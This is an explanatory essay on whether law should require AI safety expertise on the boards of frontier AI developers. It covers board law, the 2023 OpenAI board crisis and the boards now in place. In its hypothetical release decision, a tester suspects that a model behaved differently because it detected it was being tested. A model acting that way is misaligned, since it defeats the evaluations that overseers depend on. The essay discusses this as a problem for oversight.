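# Requiring AI safety and technical expertise on the boards of frontier AI companies

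## What does a company board do, and what would an expertise requirement change?

A company's board of directors appoints and removes the chief executive and oversees management. Some lawyers and policy researchers want the law to impose an expertise requirement on the boards of frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable at the time. An expertise requirement is a binding rule that one or more directors, or the board as a whole, have specified knowledge or experience, in this case of AI safety or risk management. Ordinary company law has no such requirement. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, the general statute requires only that a director be a human being, though a company may add other qualifications in its charter or bylaws.

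What such a rule would change depends on what directors decide, and on how much they get to see before they decide it.

### What directors decide, and what they know

The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts a corporation's business under the management or direction of its board. At any large company, the board directs the business rather than managing it. The directors choose the chief executive, approve budgets and senior pay, and have a voice in large strategic decisions such as a sale of the company. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) gives much the same list for startups backed by venture capital, where investors usually hold some of the board seats. Executives make the other decisions, which at an AI developer include how to train a model, which tests to run on it and, unless the board has reserved the decision for itself, when to release it.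 The directors can vote to take back most of the decisions they have left to executives.

Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present can pass a motion. If only four members of a seven-person board attend a meeting, three of them can decide the vote. A lone director who understands the technology can therefore lose every vote. However, the company's charter can give a particular director extra votes or let the holders of one class of stock elect their own director.

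Boards do much of their detailed work in committees of a few directors. Large listed companies usually have an audit committee to oversee the accounts and auditors, a compensation committee for executive pay, and a nominating committee to look for new directors. Some also have a risk committee, which oversees how the company identifies and limits its risks, or a safety committee, which oversees the danger its products or operations pose to people. Under Delaware law, a committee can consist of a single director and can exercise nearly all the powers of the full board, though it cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that need a shareholder vote. A committee's powers in practice depend on the resolution that created it, so one safety committee may be able to stop a product launch while another only receives a quarterly presentation.

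Outside directors, who do not work at the company, mostly know what its managers tell them. In *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Robert Maciejko and three co-authors, who advise boards or teach management, say boards commonly leave AI to the chief technology officer and get a "sanitized two-page update once a quarter". The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 said they did so because he had not been consistently candid with them. Delaware law fully protects directors when they rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or outside experts, provided the company chose the person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's competence.

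### Independence and control

The usual remedy for dependence on management is the independent director, who is not an employee and has no material tie to the company or its executives, as the applicable rule defines it. For listed companies, the exchange defines independence and the board applies the definition. The *New York Stock Exchange Listed Company Manual* counts a director as independent only once the board has determined that the director has "no material relationship" with the company. Nasdaq's test, as the Securities Law Blog explains it, is whether the board thinks a relationship would interfere with independent judgment. Certain relationships disqualify a person outright, but owning the company's stock is not among them. Nasdaq also requires a majority of the board, and every member of the audit, nominating and compensation committees, to be independent. These exchange rules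 do not bind private companies.

Courts can examine a director's independence more closely than a board does. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware courts considered whether Rankin, a director of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, could be impartial in deciding whether to sue Paul Kruse, a senior executive whose family had long led the company. Rankin had started as the administrative assistant of Kruse's father and risen over 28 years to chief financial officer. The family had also led a fundraising drive that got a college building named after Rankin. The lower court found him impartial because he had once voted against Kruse on whether to separate the jobs of chief executive and chairman. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that voting against a friend on a point of governance is much easier than suing him.

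Even a director with no ties depends on shareholders to keep the seat. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can, with some exceptions, remove a director without cause. This matters most in a controlled company, where a single person or group has enough votes to choose the directors. NYSE (2026) sets the threshold at more than 50% of the votes and exempts such companies from some of its board rules. Nasdaq does the same, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Delaware's own definition of a controlling stockholder is broader. It can include someone with a third of the votes who also has managerial authority, if the two together amount to the power of a majority owner. An expertise requirement at a controlled company would oblige the controller to seat an expert, but the controller would still choose which one.

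### The duty of oversight

Directors who ignore a danger to the company can, in principle, have to pay for the harm themselves. Their duty to watch for such dangers is called the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 Delaware case. The state's Supreme Court adopted it ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. Under that decision, the law firm Morris James reported at the time, directors can be liable only if they utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, so that warnings never reached them. In either case, the plaintiff must show bad faith, not just carelessness.

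*Marchand* made the duty easier to enforce. Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three customers. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received alarming test reports before the deaths, but the board minutes did not mention them, although some favorable news about food safety did reach the board. The directors answered that Blue Bell had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent government inspections. The court replied that these were matters of management, and that there was no system for bringing the company's most important risk to the board. It let the lawsuit proceed without deciding whether the directors were liable.

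The duty is narrower than the Blue Bell case may suggest. A plaintiff usually loses if the board had a relevant committee, regular reports, or an outside monitor. Delaware judges dismissed such claims against directors of General Motors after customers had died, and against directors of Citigroup after the bank lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. The General Motors plaintiffs essentially argued that an existing system should have been better, which was not enough. Directors also do not need to master the business. The original *Caremark* opinion rejected the idea that they must "possess detailed information about all aspects of the operation of the enterprise".

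Suppose an AI developer's board creates a safety committee, schedules a quarterly report on dangerous capabilities, reads each report in good faith and acts on the warnings it notices. Its directors would very probably defeat a *Caremark* claim even if none of them could tell a good safety test from a worthless one. An expertise requirement is meant to put people on the board who can tell the difference.

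### Five forms a rule can take

Proposals and precedents take roughly five forms, listed here from least to most restrictive for the company.

1. Expertise disclosure. The company has to say whether it has an expert director, and it may lawfully answer no. Any pressure to appoint one comes from investors, customers and the press.
2. Appoint an expert or explain why not. An expert director becomes the norm, and a company without one has to publish its reasons. How much this achieves depends on whether anybody objects to a feeble reason.
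3. One designated expert on a committee. The company must seat at least one person whose knowledge or experience meets a written definition. The American rule for the risk committees of large banks works this way.
4. Collective competence. The standard is the knowledge of the whole board, not that of one member. Several directors who each know a part may satisfy it, and a board with one brilliant specialist and six bewildered colleagues may fail. Somebody, normally a regulator, has to do the judging.
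5. A regulator's approval of each director. Nobody takes up a seat until an official has examined the person's record, so the shareholders no longer have the last word.

Fan and Nguyen propose a stricter version of the designated expert. They would amend state corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee of three independent directors, all AI safety experts from universities, AI labs or elsewhere in the private sector. As a precedent, they cite a regulation that they read as requiring public companies to have audit, compensation and nominating committees. It comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees American securities markets. But the passages they quote only require a company to disclose whether it has such committees, and disclosure is the mildest form on the list. The firmer obligations are in the stock exchanges'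 rules. Those rules are a real precedent for a mandatory committee, but they bind only companies that have chosen to list their shares, and many startups have not.

### Four kinds of "AI expertise"

Any rule that requires more than disclosure must define who counts as an expert, and "AI expertise" can mean at least four things. To see how they differ, suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. Its policy forbids release if the model succeeds at a certain kind of cyberattack in more than 10% of attempts. In testing, the model succeeded in two of 40 attempts (5%), and management's paper to the board reports a pass. One tester has written a dissenting memo. She believes the model behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested.

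Machine learning expertise is knowledge of how people build, train and measure these systems. A director who has it would ask how much 40 attempts can show. Two successes in 40 are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 17%, so the test has not established that the model is below the line. The director would also ask whether the team tested the exact version it intends to ship, with the tools and computing time that a paying customer could give it.

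AI safety research studies how AI systems come to act in ways their makers did not intend, and how to detect and prevent this. A director from that field would start with the memo. A low score can mean that the model is unable to do the task or that it did not do it on this occasion, so the director would ask what evidence distinguishes the two. They would ask whether the testers read the model's written reasoning for signs that it had identified the test, and whether they repeated the exercise in a setting more like ordinary use.

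Security experts think about adversaries who keep trying. If the true success rate is 5% and each try is independent, someone who tries twenty times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A director with a security background would ask whether the company's safeguards were switched on during the test and how easily a determined user could get around them. They would also consider theft, because anyone who copied the model's weights, the numbers that are learned in training and determine its behavior, could run it without safeguards.

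A director who has managed risk in large organisations would know to ask questions that require hardly any knowledge of AI. These include who set the limit at 10%, whether anyone has moved it, and whether the testers report to the executive whose launch they might delay. The director might also ask whether the memo reached the board because a procedure sent it there or because a colleague forwarded it in alarm. Another question is who can withdraw the model on the day after release, and whether that person has ever rehearsed doing so.

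Few people could ask all of these questions and understand the answers. A rule that required only "AI expertise" would accept a machine-learning researcher who had never thought about attackers, and a rule that required risk experience would accept a former bank officer who did not question the 5%. But Blue Bell's board did not need a microbiologist to ask why no safety reports were arriving.

### The argument for a requirement, and the doubt

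One argument for a requirement is that directors who cannot understand a safety test have to rely on the people whose product the test might delay, and the law protects that reliance. Fan and Nguyen add that voluntary arrangements have not solved the problem. OpenAI had a nonprofit parent with a safety mission, yet senior safety staff resigned in May 2024 because, on Fan and Nguyen's account, they believed the company had repeatedly failed to address their concerns. A standing committee of independent experts would give staff somewhere to take such concerns, and would oversee regular safety audits much as an audit committee oversees financial ones. Fan and Nguyen admit that this would cost young companies money they would rather spend on building models, but think the danger justifies it. Surveys also suggest that few directors have the relevant knowledge. Maciejko and his co-authors cite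 a Conference Board finding that only 23% of directors call themselves fluent in AI. However, that figure covers companies in general, most of which use AI rather than build it, so it is weak evidence about the boards of frontier developers.

The main objection to an expertise requirement is that these boards may lack information and power more than knowledge. An expert director still reads the papers that management sends, has one vote, and can be removed by shareholders. Maciejko and his co-authors argue on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the boards that govern AI well will be those that ask the right questions, insist on evidence and hold managers to account, not necessarily those with the most sophisticated technology committees. They would spread the work over existing committees rather than create a new one, though their advice is for companies that adopt AI. A board that wants technical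 help can hire it, and Delaware law protects directors who rely on a well-chosen adviser. Appointing an expert might even make the other directors less watchful, if they stop pressing management on safety and leave that to the expert. On this view, a board would gain more from a guaranteed supply of unedited test results and a firm power to stop a release than from a change in its membership.

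## What role did board composition play in the 2023 OpenAI crisis?

OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Four days later it agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. Critics of expertise requirements argue that boards lack information and power more than expertise. OpenAI is a good test of that argument because its directors knew a lot about AI and had unusually strong legal powers.

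OpenAI's board governed a nonprofit, which controlled the for-profit company that built the models and took investors' money. The nonprofit's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that outperforms people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Because a nonprofit has no owners, Microsoft's investment of billions of dollars in the business gave it no vote on who sat on the board. The directors themselves appointed and removed board members.

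### Six directors and three empty seats

The board began 2023 with nine members. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left in March because his investments in other AI companies might conflict with the role. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, left the same month. She is also the mother of some of Musk's children (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*), and Musk was then setting up a rival AI company. Will Hurd, a former congressman and CIA officer, left in the summer to run for president. The remaining six directors did not fill the three empty seats.

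| Director | Position in November 2023 | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Former president of the startup investor Y Combinator |
| Greg Brockman | Chairman of the board and president of the company | Engineer, former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | One of the best-known researchers in machine learning |
| Adam D'Angelo | Independent director | Chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, former chief technology officer of Facebook |
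| Tasha McCauley | Independent director since 2018 | Technology entrepreneur and AI educator |
| Helen Toner | Independent director | AI policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology |

The board had plenty of expertise in machine learning, one of the four kinds of AI expertise. Sutskever also worked on safety, co-leading a team that OpenAI had set up that July to find ways to keep very capable AI under human control. Toner knew AI policy, which overlaps with safety research but is a different field. Nobody on the board was a security specialist or had made a career of managing risk in large organisations.

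OpenAI could therefore have met a requirement for one AI expert by naming Sutskever, who worked for Altman. A requirement for an independent safety expert would have been harder to meet, and the board fell far short of the three-person committee that Fan and Nguyen propose. Toner was the obvious candidate for the independent expert. When OpenAI's lawyer later asked Sutskever under oath whether he considered Toner and McCauley experts in AI safety, his lawyer objected, and Sutskever never answered.

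### Five days in November

Sutskever began the process of removing Altman. In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had considered doing so for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting until the board's majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after the departures of 2023. He took his complaints to the three independent directors, who asked him for screenshots. He then sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He did not send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

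Toner's seat was already in dispute. In October she had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with that of its rival Anthropic. Fortune (2024) reported her claim that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported her removal.

In a comment reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that Helen Toner's departure would have given Altman a temporary majority on the board, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. Gwern said this was also why the board had been unable to agree on replacements. Five directors would have remained, so Altman would have needed Sutskever's vote as well as Brockman's. But Sutskever was by then compiling the case against Altman, so Altman may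 have been wrong to expect a majority.

On 17 November Sutskever and the three independent directors removed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as an executive. He quit the same day (Fortune, 2023).

The next day, according to Sutskever, the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, which would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the merger, the others were more receptive, and the talks soon ended over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Toner has publicly disputed this account, as the Marketing AI Institute noted. Sutskever also described a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, which they considered inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission.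 Fortune (2023) reported that she later defended the remark, and that a lawyer had told her that unless she resigned at once, she would breach her fiduciary duties, the legal duties a director owes the organisation.

Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo had come from Murati, but within two days of Altman's firing she was trying to rehire him. The directors replaced her on 19 November with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing.

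On Monday 20 November, most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. In an open letter to the board, they wrote that they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". They complained that the directors had never produced written evidence for their allegations, and demanded that the whole board resign. Published counts of signatories differ mainly because people kept signing. Press reports that morning gave about 500 names, and by the evening more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees had signed, or at least nine in ten. Some later accounts give over 750.

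Sutskever signed too. He expressed regret for his part in the board's actions and voted to reinstate Altman, whom he had accused, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The board agreed to rehire Altman on 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Altman has testified that he returned at the board's invitation. Musk's lawyer pressed him in court about his conditions for returning. California Insider (2026) described these as removing the original board and vetting a new one with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive.

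### Why the directors acted

The board announced that it had removed Altman for a lack of candor after "a deliberative review process", but gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). Toner gave examples in a 2024 interview, saying that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said he always had an innocuous explanation for each incident, and that after years of this all four directors concluded they could not believe what he told them.

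More details emerged in spring 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the nonprofit mission. Toner testified that she had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) report her saying that a pattern of behavior, rather than any single act, led to Altman's dismissal. McCauley cited resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior executives. She testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

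Murati similarly testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman denied trying to deceive the board and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings.

The four witnesses' accounts are not independent of one another, so their four-to-one majority is less decisive than it looks. Murati supplied most of Sutskever's material, and Sutskever's memo helped persuade the other directors. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field (2026) wrote that Murati's documents "mostly confuse her own story". Toner's and McCauley's recollections of what management failed to tell them are better evidence, because they are first-hand.

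The trial did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

The closest thing to an official finding is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the board's statement accurately gave its reasons for removing Altman, and that these did not include concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale attributed the removal to a loss of trust. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary should be read with some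 caution because OpenAI never released the full report (OODA Loop, 2024) and the two directors who oversaw the review had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. However, its findings are not especially favorable to either side.

Trust and safety were also harder to separate than the summary suggests. OpenAI had an internal panel, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed models before release. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether the company's top lawyer thought GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, had to go before the panel. There had been an earlier episode with GPT-4. In a letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan cited reports that Microsoft's Bing search engine used the model in a 2022 test in India before the panel had approved it, and added that Microsoft at first denied this. A director could worry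 about such episodes without believing that either model was dangerous. If the board could not rely on the chief executive's word about safety reviews, it had no other way of knowing whether they took place.

### Five explanations

Any explanation has to account for why four directors stopped trusting their chief executive and why they could not keep him from returning.

Lack of technical knowledge on the board explains little of the crisis. The employees who accused the board of incompetence asked for two new lead independent directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", a software executive and a politician, not for directors who understood AI better. Directors also did not need to understand safety tests to decide whether Altman had told two colleagues different things. The GPT-4 Turbo allegation is a partial exception, since someone who knew how safety reviews worked would have known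 which record to ask for. But Sutskever surely knew that too, and he admitted in his deposition that he had not known whether the model had gone through the review panel and had relied on what Murati told him.

The board's inexperience explains more of what happened. Sutskever, himself a director, thought the process was rushed and told OpenAI's lawyer that this was because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever's memo named several people who could have confirmed or denied its claims, but he spoke to none of them. He said that it had not occurred to him to do so, and he did not recall discussing it with other directors.

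A seasoned chair would probably have hired an investigator, prepared a fuller public statement and secured Murati's support before the vote. But the directors kept their plan secret because they believed Altman would outmaneuver them if he heard of it, and a formal inquiry is hard to hide from the executives it concerns. A more experienced board might also have decided to keep Altman, which would have avoided the crisis without improving oversight of him.

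Poor information best explains the loss of trust. This explanation fits the board's statement, WilmerHale's findings and the testimony of Toner and McCauley, though Altman denies that he intended to mislead anyone. The independent directors were the main ones affected, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company and almost certainly knew of ChatGPT's launch before it appeared on Twitter. To check on the chief executive, the independent directors had to depend on two of his subordinates, both of whom changed sides within days.

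Some directors had conflicts of interest, but there is little evidence that these drove the board's decision. D'Angelo's company had a chatbot product that competed with OpenAI's, as Neuron Makers points out, but he was the only director who kept his seat under the settlement. OpenAI's lawyer brought up Toner's past work for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker associated with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president. That might explain some sympathy for a merger with Anthropic, if she had any, but it doesn't explain why D'Angelo or Sutskever voted as they did. Sutskever had a financial interest in OpenAI's survival, and a collapse in 2023 would have cost him a fortune. In 2026 he confirmed a stake of about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). He testified that he was not worried about his equity that weekend,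 and the three independent directors held no equity.

The board reversed the dismissal because it could not make 700 people work for another chief executive. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, was ready to employ them all. Many employees also had a financial stake in the outcome, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors seem not to have anticipated any of this. WilmerHale found that they had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems, and Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

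The directors' inexperience made their lack of leverage worse, because they gave no evidence for their decision and so had little chance of persuading anyone. They had 52 pages of evidence, but releasing it would have exposed Murati as the source and shown how much of the case was secondhand. It is hard to say whether a careful, well-explained dismissal would have lasted, since the employees' shares and Microsoft's offer would have been just as attractive.

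### The board that followed

The initial new board had three members: Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Taylor, the chair, had been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce and had chaired Twitter's board when Musk bought the company. Summers was an economist and former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat.

Taylor and Summers, the two newcomers, had far more experience of large institutions than Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, and Summers knew financial regulation well. But nobody on the new board had worked in AI safety research or specialised in security, and with Sutskever gone it had no machine learning researcher. OpenAI had reasonably responded to a breakdown in governance by appointing people who were good at it, but this left the board for some months without a director who had the specialist knowledge to question a safety test.

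Taylor seems to have recognised the gap. In a message to staff on 29 November, which OpenAI published, he promised a board whose experience would run "from technology to safety to policy". The first additions, in March 2024, were Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation who sat on Pfizer's board; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Altman also regained his seat. Desmond-Hellmann had spent years in drug development, where products must pass safety trials before they reach the market. OpenAI's announcement credited the three newcomers with experience of global organisations and complex regulation, but did not describe any of them as knowing about AI safety.

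Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified in 2026 that she had worried at the time because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. She was a witness for Musk, but her description of the appointments matches the company's own.

In March 2024, the board also created a whistleblower hotline, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and added committees, including one on mission and strategy. The hotline helped address the problem of getting information to the board, since employees with a complaint no longer had to find a sympathetic director. The board later formed a committee dedicated to safety and security.

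### What one more safety expert could have changed

Suppose one of the three empty board seats had gone in early 2023 to a safety researcher with no stake in OpenAI and no job there.

An AI safety researcher on the board would have had the best chance to make a difference in the months before the crisis, by asking for a list of every model release and the date the Deployment Safety Board approved it. Directors could then have checked Altman's statements against a document instead of having to judge his honesty. A lawyer with no knowledge of AI could have asked for the same list, but might not have known that the panel existed or been able to tell a serious review from a cursory one. The researcher would probably also have had friends among OpenAI's safety staff, who could have provided information independently of Altman, Murati and Sutskever. Even so, management could have been slow to produce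 the records, and by Toner's account the board had been accepting plausible excuses for years.

When Sutskever's memo arrived, the expert could have checked the claim about GPT-4 Turbo by asking the people who ran the review. Most of the other allegations concerned how executives treated one another, and the expert would have been no better placed to judge those than D'Angelo, who ran a company.

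The newcomer would not have changed the outcome of the vote without changing another member's mind. Instead of four to two, the count would have been four to three with the newcomer's dissent or five to two with their support. The larger majority might have looked a little more authoritative, but it is hard to imagine the employees caring.

OpenAI's researchers backed Altman over the weekend that followed, even though Sutskever had as much standing with them as anyone. Another respected expert on the board may therefore not have helped. Shear's commitment to safety did not help him keep the job of interim chief executive either, though Altman later praised his "dedication to AI safety".

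An extra expert could have mattered more in the settlement, and a legal requirement to have one could have mattered more still. If the old board had included a safety researcher whom both sides could tolerate, that person might have stayed on alongside D'Angelo. If the law had required an independent safety expert, the parties could not lawfully have agreed on a board of only Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, except during any grace period for filling vacancies. But they would still have chosen the expert themselves, in a negotiation where Altman had most of the bargaining power.

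### Did the crisis show a need for expertise?

Supporters of a requirement can argue that OpenAI's board lacked independent directors with enough technical expertise. Ilya Sutskever, the director who knew most about the technology, was an employee with a fortune in company stock, and he withdrew his support for removing the chief executive within a week. The independent directors could not verify what the company was doing about safety, so they relied on the chief executive's word, and once they stopped believing him they saw no remedy short of removing him. Directors who could check for themselves would have had milder options, such as ordering an outside audit of the safety reviews or blocking a model's release until they had seen the paperwork. Sutskever himself concluded that secondhand knowledge should prompt further investigation, which is easier for directors who know what to look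 for. The new board's lack of safety knowledge also shows how quickly a company under pressure can lose such knowledge when no rule requires it.

Critics can reply that this board knew more about AI than almost any other in the world, and that its knowledge neither prevented the crisis nor helped the directors through it. In court, OpenAI's lawyer challenged David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side hired as an expert on nonprofits, for knowing nothing about AI technology. Schizer answered that he could judge a nonprofit board's responsibilities without that knowledge. If Altman had released a model without a required safety review, as Musk's lawyers alleged, the board should not have tolerated it even if the model turned out to be safe. Any competent director who knew the facts could reach that conclusion, but OpenAI's directors had trouble getting them.

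The critics better explain the five days of the crisis, when the board lost because it could not keep the staff. The supporters' case is stronger for the years before, when independent directors struggled to find out what was happening, and the months after, when nobody on the board specialised in safety. Toner and McCauley went further than either side, arguing in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments must regulate AI companies.

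## Who sits on frontier AI boards now, and what must those boards do?

OpenAI began to address its board's lack of AI safety knowledge in August 2024, when Zico Kolter joined. He directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and OpenAI describes his work as mostly about AI safety, alignment and the robustness of machine learning systems (how well they withstand attempts to fool them). A second safety researcher, Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. Both are directors of the nonprofit that controls the company building the models, but neither has a vote on the company's own board.

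### Who chooses the directors

Boards change often, so each row of the table has its own date. By signing the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026, all five developers promised to have an independent board committee oversee their safety controls.

| Company and date | Who chooses the directors | Board oversight of AI safety | Directors with a record in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
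| OpenAI, September 2026 | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation | Kolter and Christiano, on the Foundation's board only |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses some, stockholders the others | The whole board, with the trust | Dario Amodei, the chief executive |
| Alphabet, owner of Google DeepMind, June 2025 | Stockholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes | Audit and compliance committee, along with other risks | None with a career in the field |
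| Meta, June 2025 | Stockholders; Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes | Audit and risk oversight committee, along with other risks | None with a career in the field |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI, early 2026 | Elon Musk, who has most of the votes | Committee promised under the Accord | None among its best-known directors, such as president Gwynne Shotwell and investor Antonio Gracias |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is its only director with a record in safety research. He was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out much of the field's early agenda. Like OpenAI in 2023, Anthropic could therefore name an insider as its one AI safety expert but had no obvious independent candidate. Its outside directors in February 2026 were Yasmin Razavi, an investor at Spark Capital; Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent; Reed Hastings, a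 co-founder of Netflix; and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors.

Alphabet and Meta have directors who know a great deal about computers. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on processor design. Marc Andreessen, who has been on Meta's board since 2008, co-wrote one of the first popular web browsers. He also argued in a 2023 essay that the idea of AI deciding to kill people, a main worry in AI safety, is a category error. Both men might qualify under a loosely worded rule on "AI expertise", though neither has worked on AI safety.

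xAI engaged a safety researcher without giving him a seat. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, became an adviser to the company in 2023. An adviser may know as much as any director, but he has no vote and no right to see the board's papers.

### OpenAI's two boards

In a restructuring completed on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance a stated public purpose against stockholders' financial interests, among other things. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owned 26% of the shares when the deal closed, but it has special voting rights that let it appoint all of the company's directors and replace them at any time. Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors owned the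 rest.

In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors: chief executive Sam Altman, Kolter, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, infrastructure investor Adebayo Ogunlesi, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. All except Kolter were also directors of the company.

In July the OpenAI Foundation named two bankers to its own board and OpenAI Group's: David Vélez, the founder of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of BNY. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected the appointments with a possible stock market listing in 2027. A listing would bring OpenAI Group under the exchanges' rules on independent directors for the first time, although it might be exempt as a controlled company because the Foundation picks its whole board.

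Vince's most relevant past job was chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs, so OpenAI now has a director who has managed risk in a very large organisation. Nakasone is a security specialist, Kolter knows machine learning and safety research, and Christiano is one of the best-known safety researchers. Together they cover all four kinds of AI expertise.

However, they do not all vote on the same board. If nobody has left since June, the company's board has nine voting directors, including Nakasone and Vince but no AI safety researcher. OpenAI would therefore violate a law that required the company developing the models to have a safety expert on its board, even though its parent's board has two. The drafters of such a law would have to decide whether a parent's directors count.

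### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were Altman, D'Angelo and Seligman. Altman was helping to oversee the safety decisions of a company he ran. That September, he and Taylor left the committee, Kolter became its chair, and OpenAI said the committee could delay a model's release. Inside Philanthropy identified D'Angelo and Nakasone as members in August 2026, shortly before Christiano joined.

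The committee owes its present position largely to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI wanted these two to let its restructuring proceed. Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in the two documents.

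Some of these concessions give the committee real power. It remains part of the Foundation, so the company's investors don't control it. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also secured the committee's authority to require safety measures, including halting a release. When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they may not consider stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain calls this the most important concession because it leaves OpenAI's mission as the only thing the directors may consider.

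Suppose the committee's staff want two more months of testing, and the delay would cost the company a billion dollars in sales. The directors could weigh the lost sales against the benefit of waiting if this were an ordinary decision, but not if it were a safety decision. A lot may therefore depend on how they classify it. Executives can present a shorter round of tests as a matter of scheduling, but directors who know what the missing tests were for are harder to persuade.

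As the committee's chair, Kolter cannot sit on the company's board. He attends its meetings as a non-voting observer, so he can report what management tells the other directors back to his committee. This keeps the person with the most influence over a release out of decisions about revenue and fundraising. It also partly addresses a problem from 2023, when the independent directors often did not know what was happening at the company.

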